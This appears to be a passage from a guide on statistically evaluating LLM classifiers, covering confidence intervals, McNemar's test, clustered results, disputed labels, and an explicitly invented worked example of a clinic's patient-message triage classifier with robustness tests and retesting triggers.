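With 17 serious failures in 300 lease questions, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 3.6% to 8.9%. Unlike simpler formulas, the Wilson formula never gives a negative lower limit when failures are rare.

Comparing two separate intervals wastes information when both classifiers have labelled the same cases. Suppose classifiers A and B each label 500 messages.

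| | B right | B wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 420 | 14 | 434 |
| A wrong | 4 | 62 | 66 |
| Total | 424 | 76 | 500 |

A is 86.8% accurate and B 84.8%, and their intervals overlap heavily (84% to 89% and 81% to 88%). McNemar's test ignores the 482 messages on which both were right or both were wrong. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. With d disagreements, of which the smaller group has s,

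p-value = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, s)] / 2ᵈ

When the groups are equal, the p-value is 1. For d = 18 and s = 4, it is 0.03, so a split this uneven would be unusual if the classifiers were equally accurate. The same test can check whether typos change one classifier's accuracy, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes as the two groups. It cannot show that labels are stable, because 50 changes in each direction give a p-value of 1.

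Liang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the first and last versions of their lease system and found clear differences in trustworthy responses and serious failures. They report no such test for their most striking comparison, between two versions with identical accuracy but 72.0% and 78.0% trustworthy responses. The intervals for these percentages overlap, and without the number of cases on which the two versions disagreed, readers cannot tell whether the six-point gap could be due to chance.

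### Several versions of one case

Five versions of 400 messages give 2,000 results but not 2,000 independent cases, because a hard message tends to fail in every version. If ρ is the correlation between results for the same message, and each message has m versions, the results are worth about

(number of results) / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 results are worth 2,000 / 3 ≈ 667. An evaluator who ignored this would report an interval that was too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

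One simple remedy is to give each message a single result, such as "failed in at least one version", and use the ordinary formulas. Another is a cluster bootstrap, which keeps all the results. It repeatedly draws whole messages at random, with all their versions, and recalculates the rate each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates.

Versions of a case also have to stay in the same data split, or the test set will contain near-copies of cases used to write the prompt. Liang and colleagues kept questions about the same legal issue together for this reason. Their analysis still treats the 300 test questions as independent, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Results from repeated training runs are also not independent when the runs are tested on the same cases. Saeed and colleagues tested three runs of each model this way, so they treated their counts of exceeded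 limits as descriptive.

### Disputed reference labels

Sometimes the classifier disagrees with a label that experts also dispute. Suppose two nurses label 500 messages and disagree on 40, and the classifier is right on 430 of the other 460. Its accuracy is 93.5% on the undisputed messages. Its accuracy on all 500 is between 86% if every disputed case counts as wrong and 94% if every one counts as right. If two classifiers differ only on disputed cases, the test does not show which is better.

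Experts should settle disputes before anyone sees the classifier's labels, because a plausible label could influence them. If two labels are both reasonable, the evaluator can accept either. Referring such a case to a person may also be correct.

An unclear question can make a classifier look inaccurate. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* asked models whether the patients in 300 invented triage notes needed "immediate care". The reference labels counted only patients who needed resuscitation, but most of the models also answered yes for urgent patients, and five model configurations scored exactly 66.7%. Stating in the question that urgent patients did not count raised the accuracy of the five larger models in the follow-up test by 15 to 25 points.

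### A worked evaluation

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A clinic uses an LLM classifier to label patients' messages "emergency", "same day" or "routine". The classifier gives a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation with each label. If the score reaches a threshold, the clinic's software acts on the label. Otherwise, a nurse reads the message.

**Data.** The clinic uses one message per patient and divides the messages by date.

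| Split | Messages | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development, January–February | 500 | Write the prompt and collect real misspellings |
| Calibration, March–April | 1,000 | Set the threshold |
| Test, May–June | 1,000, plus 300 emergencies from older records | First attempt |
| Reserve, July–August | 1,000, plus 300 other old emergencies | Second attempt, if the first fails |

Two nurses label every message before the classifier runs. If they choose neighbouring labels, either counts as correct. If one chooses "emergency" and the other "routine", a doctor decides. For the extra emergencies, the clinic uses only cases that both nurses called emergencies.

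The classifier labels each message twice and also labels a version with misspellings taken from the development messages. A nurse checks a sample of the misspelled versions to confirm that the correct label has not changed. The clinic also removes a decisive fact from each of 200 messages, which the classifier should then refer.

To test explanations, staff take 200 accepted messages labelled "emergency" or "same day" whose identical copy got the same outcome. An explanation passes if replacing the facts it cites with harmless ones changes the outcome and replacing the other facts does not.

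The clinic writes down its limits before the first test. It allows two attempts, so each result has to meet its limit with 97.5% confidence, which keeps the chance of wrongly approving the classifier at 5% or less. Requiring the classifier to pass several tests does not increase that chance, because a classifier that truly exceeds one limit can be approved only if it passes the test for that limit by luck.

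The clinic also decides in advance what will happen if the classifier fails a limit. If it fails the explanation limit, staff and patients will not see its explanations. If it fails any other limit, the program will not be allowed to act on its labels.

**Results.** On the first attempt, the clinic uses a threshold set on the original calibration messages. The figures in brackets are the confidence limits.

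| | Limit | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels among accepted, original text | At most 3% | 12 of 720 (2.9%) | 5 of 610 (1.9%) |
| Wrong labels among accepted, misspelled text | At most 3% | 24 of 690 (5.1%), fail | 8 of 585 (2.7%) |
| Emergencies accepted under a lower label in either version | At most 2% | 4 of 300 (3.4%), fail | 1 of 300 (1.8%) |
| Messages without a decisive fact that got a label | At most 15% | 18 of 200 (13.9%) | 11 of 200 (9.6%) |
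| Coverage, misspelled text | At least 40% | 690 of 1,000 (66%) | 585 of 1,000 (55%) |
| Explanations that pass | At least 80% | 148 of 200, fail | 151 of 200, fail |

If the clinic had tested only tidy text, the classifier would have passed the first attempt on every measure except explanations. After the failure, the clinic adds misspelled versions of the calibration messages and sets a stricter threshold without using the first test set. It runs the second attempt on the reserve messages.

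The referral flip rate between original and misspelled text was 12.0% on the first attempt and 10.5% on the second, compared with 2% between identical copies both times. The clinic uses this rate to plan nurses' workload. It set no limit on the rate because it already limits errors among accepted messages in both the original and misspelled versions.

The clinic decides to let the program act on accepted labels at the stricter threshold but to withhold the explanations. A patient who asks for reasons receives a counterfactual that staff have checked by running the classifier on the changed message, such as "without the arm pain, your message would have been labelled 'same day'".

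The one exception is messages from patients writing in a second language. The second attempt included 60 accepted messages from this group. The classifier made no errors on them, but a sample of 60 is too small to show that the error rate is below 6%. Nurses will read all such messages until the clinic has labelled enough of them to test the 3% limit.

**Triggers for retesting.** The clinic repeats the full evaluation on new messages after any of these events:

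- Someone changes the model, the prompt, the list of labels or the software that runs them. Bundling questions counts as a change, because asking two questions in one request changed 15.2% of one model's multiple-choice answers in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*
- A monthly run of 200 saved messages gives clearly more changed outcomes than two runs on the same day.
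- The mix of predicted labels shifts. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, a check on this mix detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each label was, which monitors of confidence and text content missed.
- The clinic starts serving a new site or a new group of patients.

Explanations need retesting even if an update leaves the labels unchanged. Brom and Weigang found that two versions of Jev made the same decision on about 99% of requests, but the part of the request they estimated to have the most influence differed in 9% to 10% of them.

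Nurses also audit 25 randomly chosen accepted messages each week. If they find an emergency with a lower label, the program stops acting on labels until a doctor has reviewed the case. The clinic does not rely on automatic threshold updates to handle a sudden change. Brom and Weigang simulated changes that made a model less accurate. Recertifying the threshold in every period worked better than retraining the model, but in one simulation accuracy among accepted cases still fell below the target in 37% of the periods after the change.
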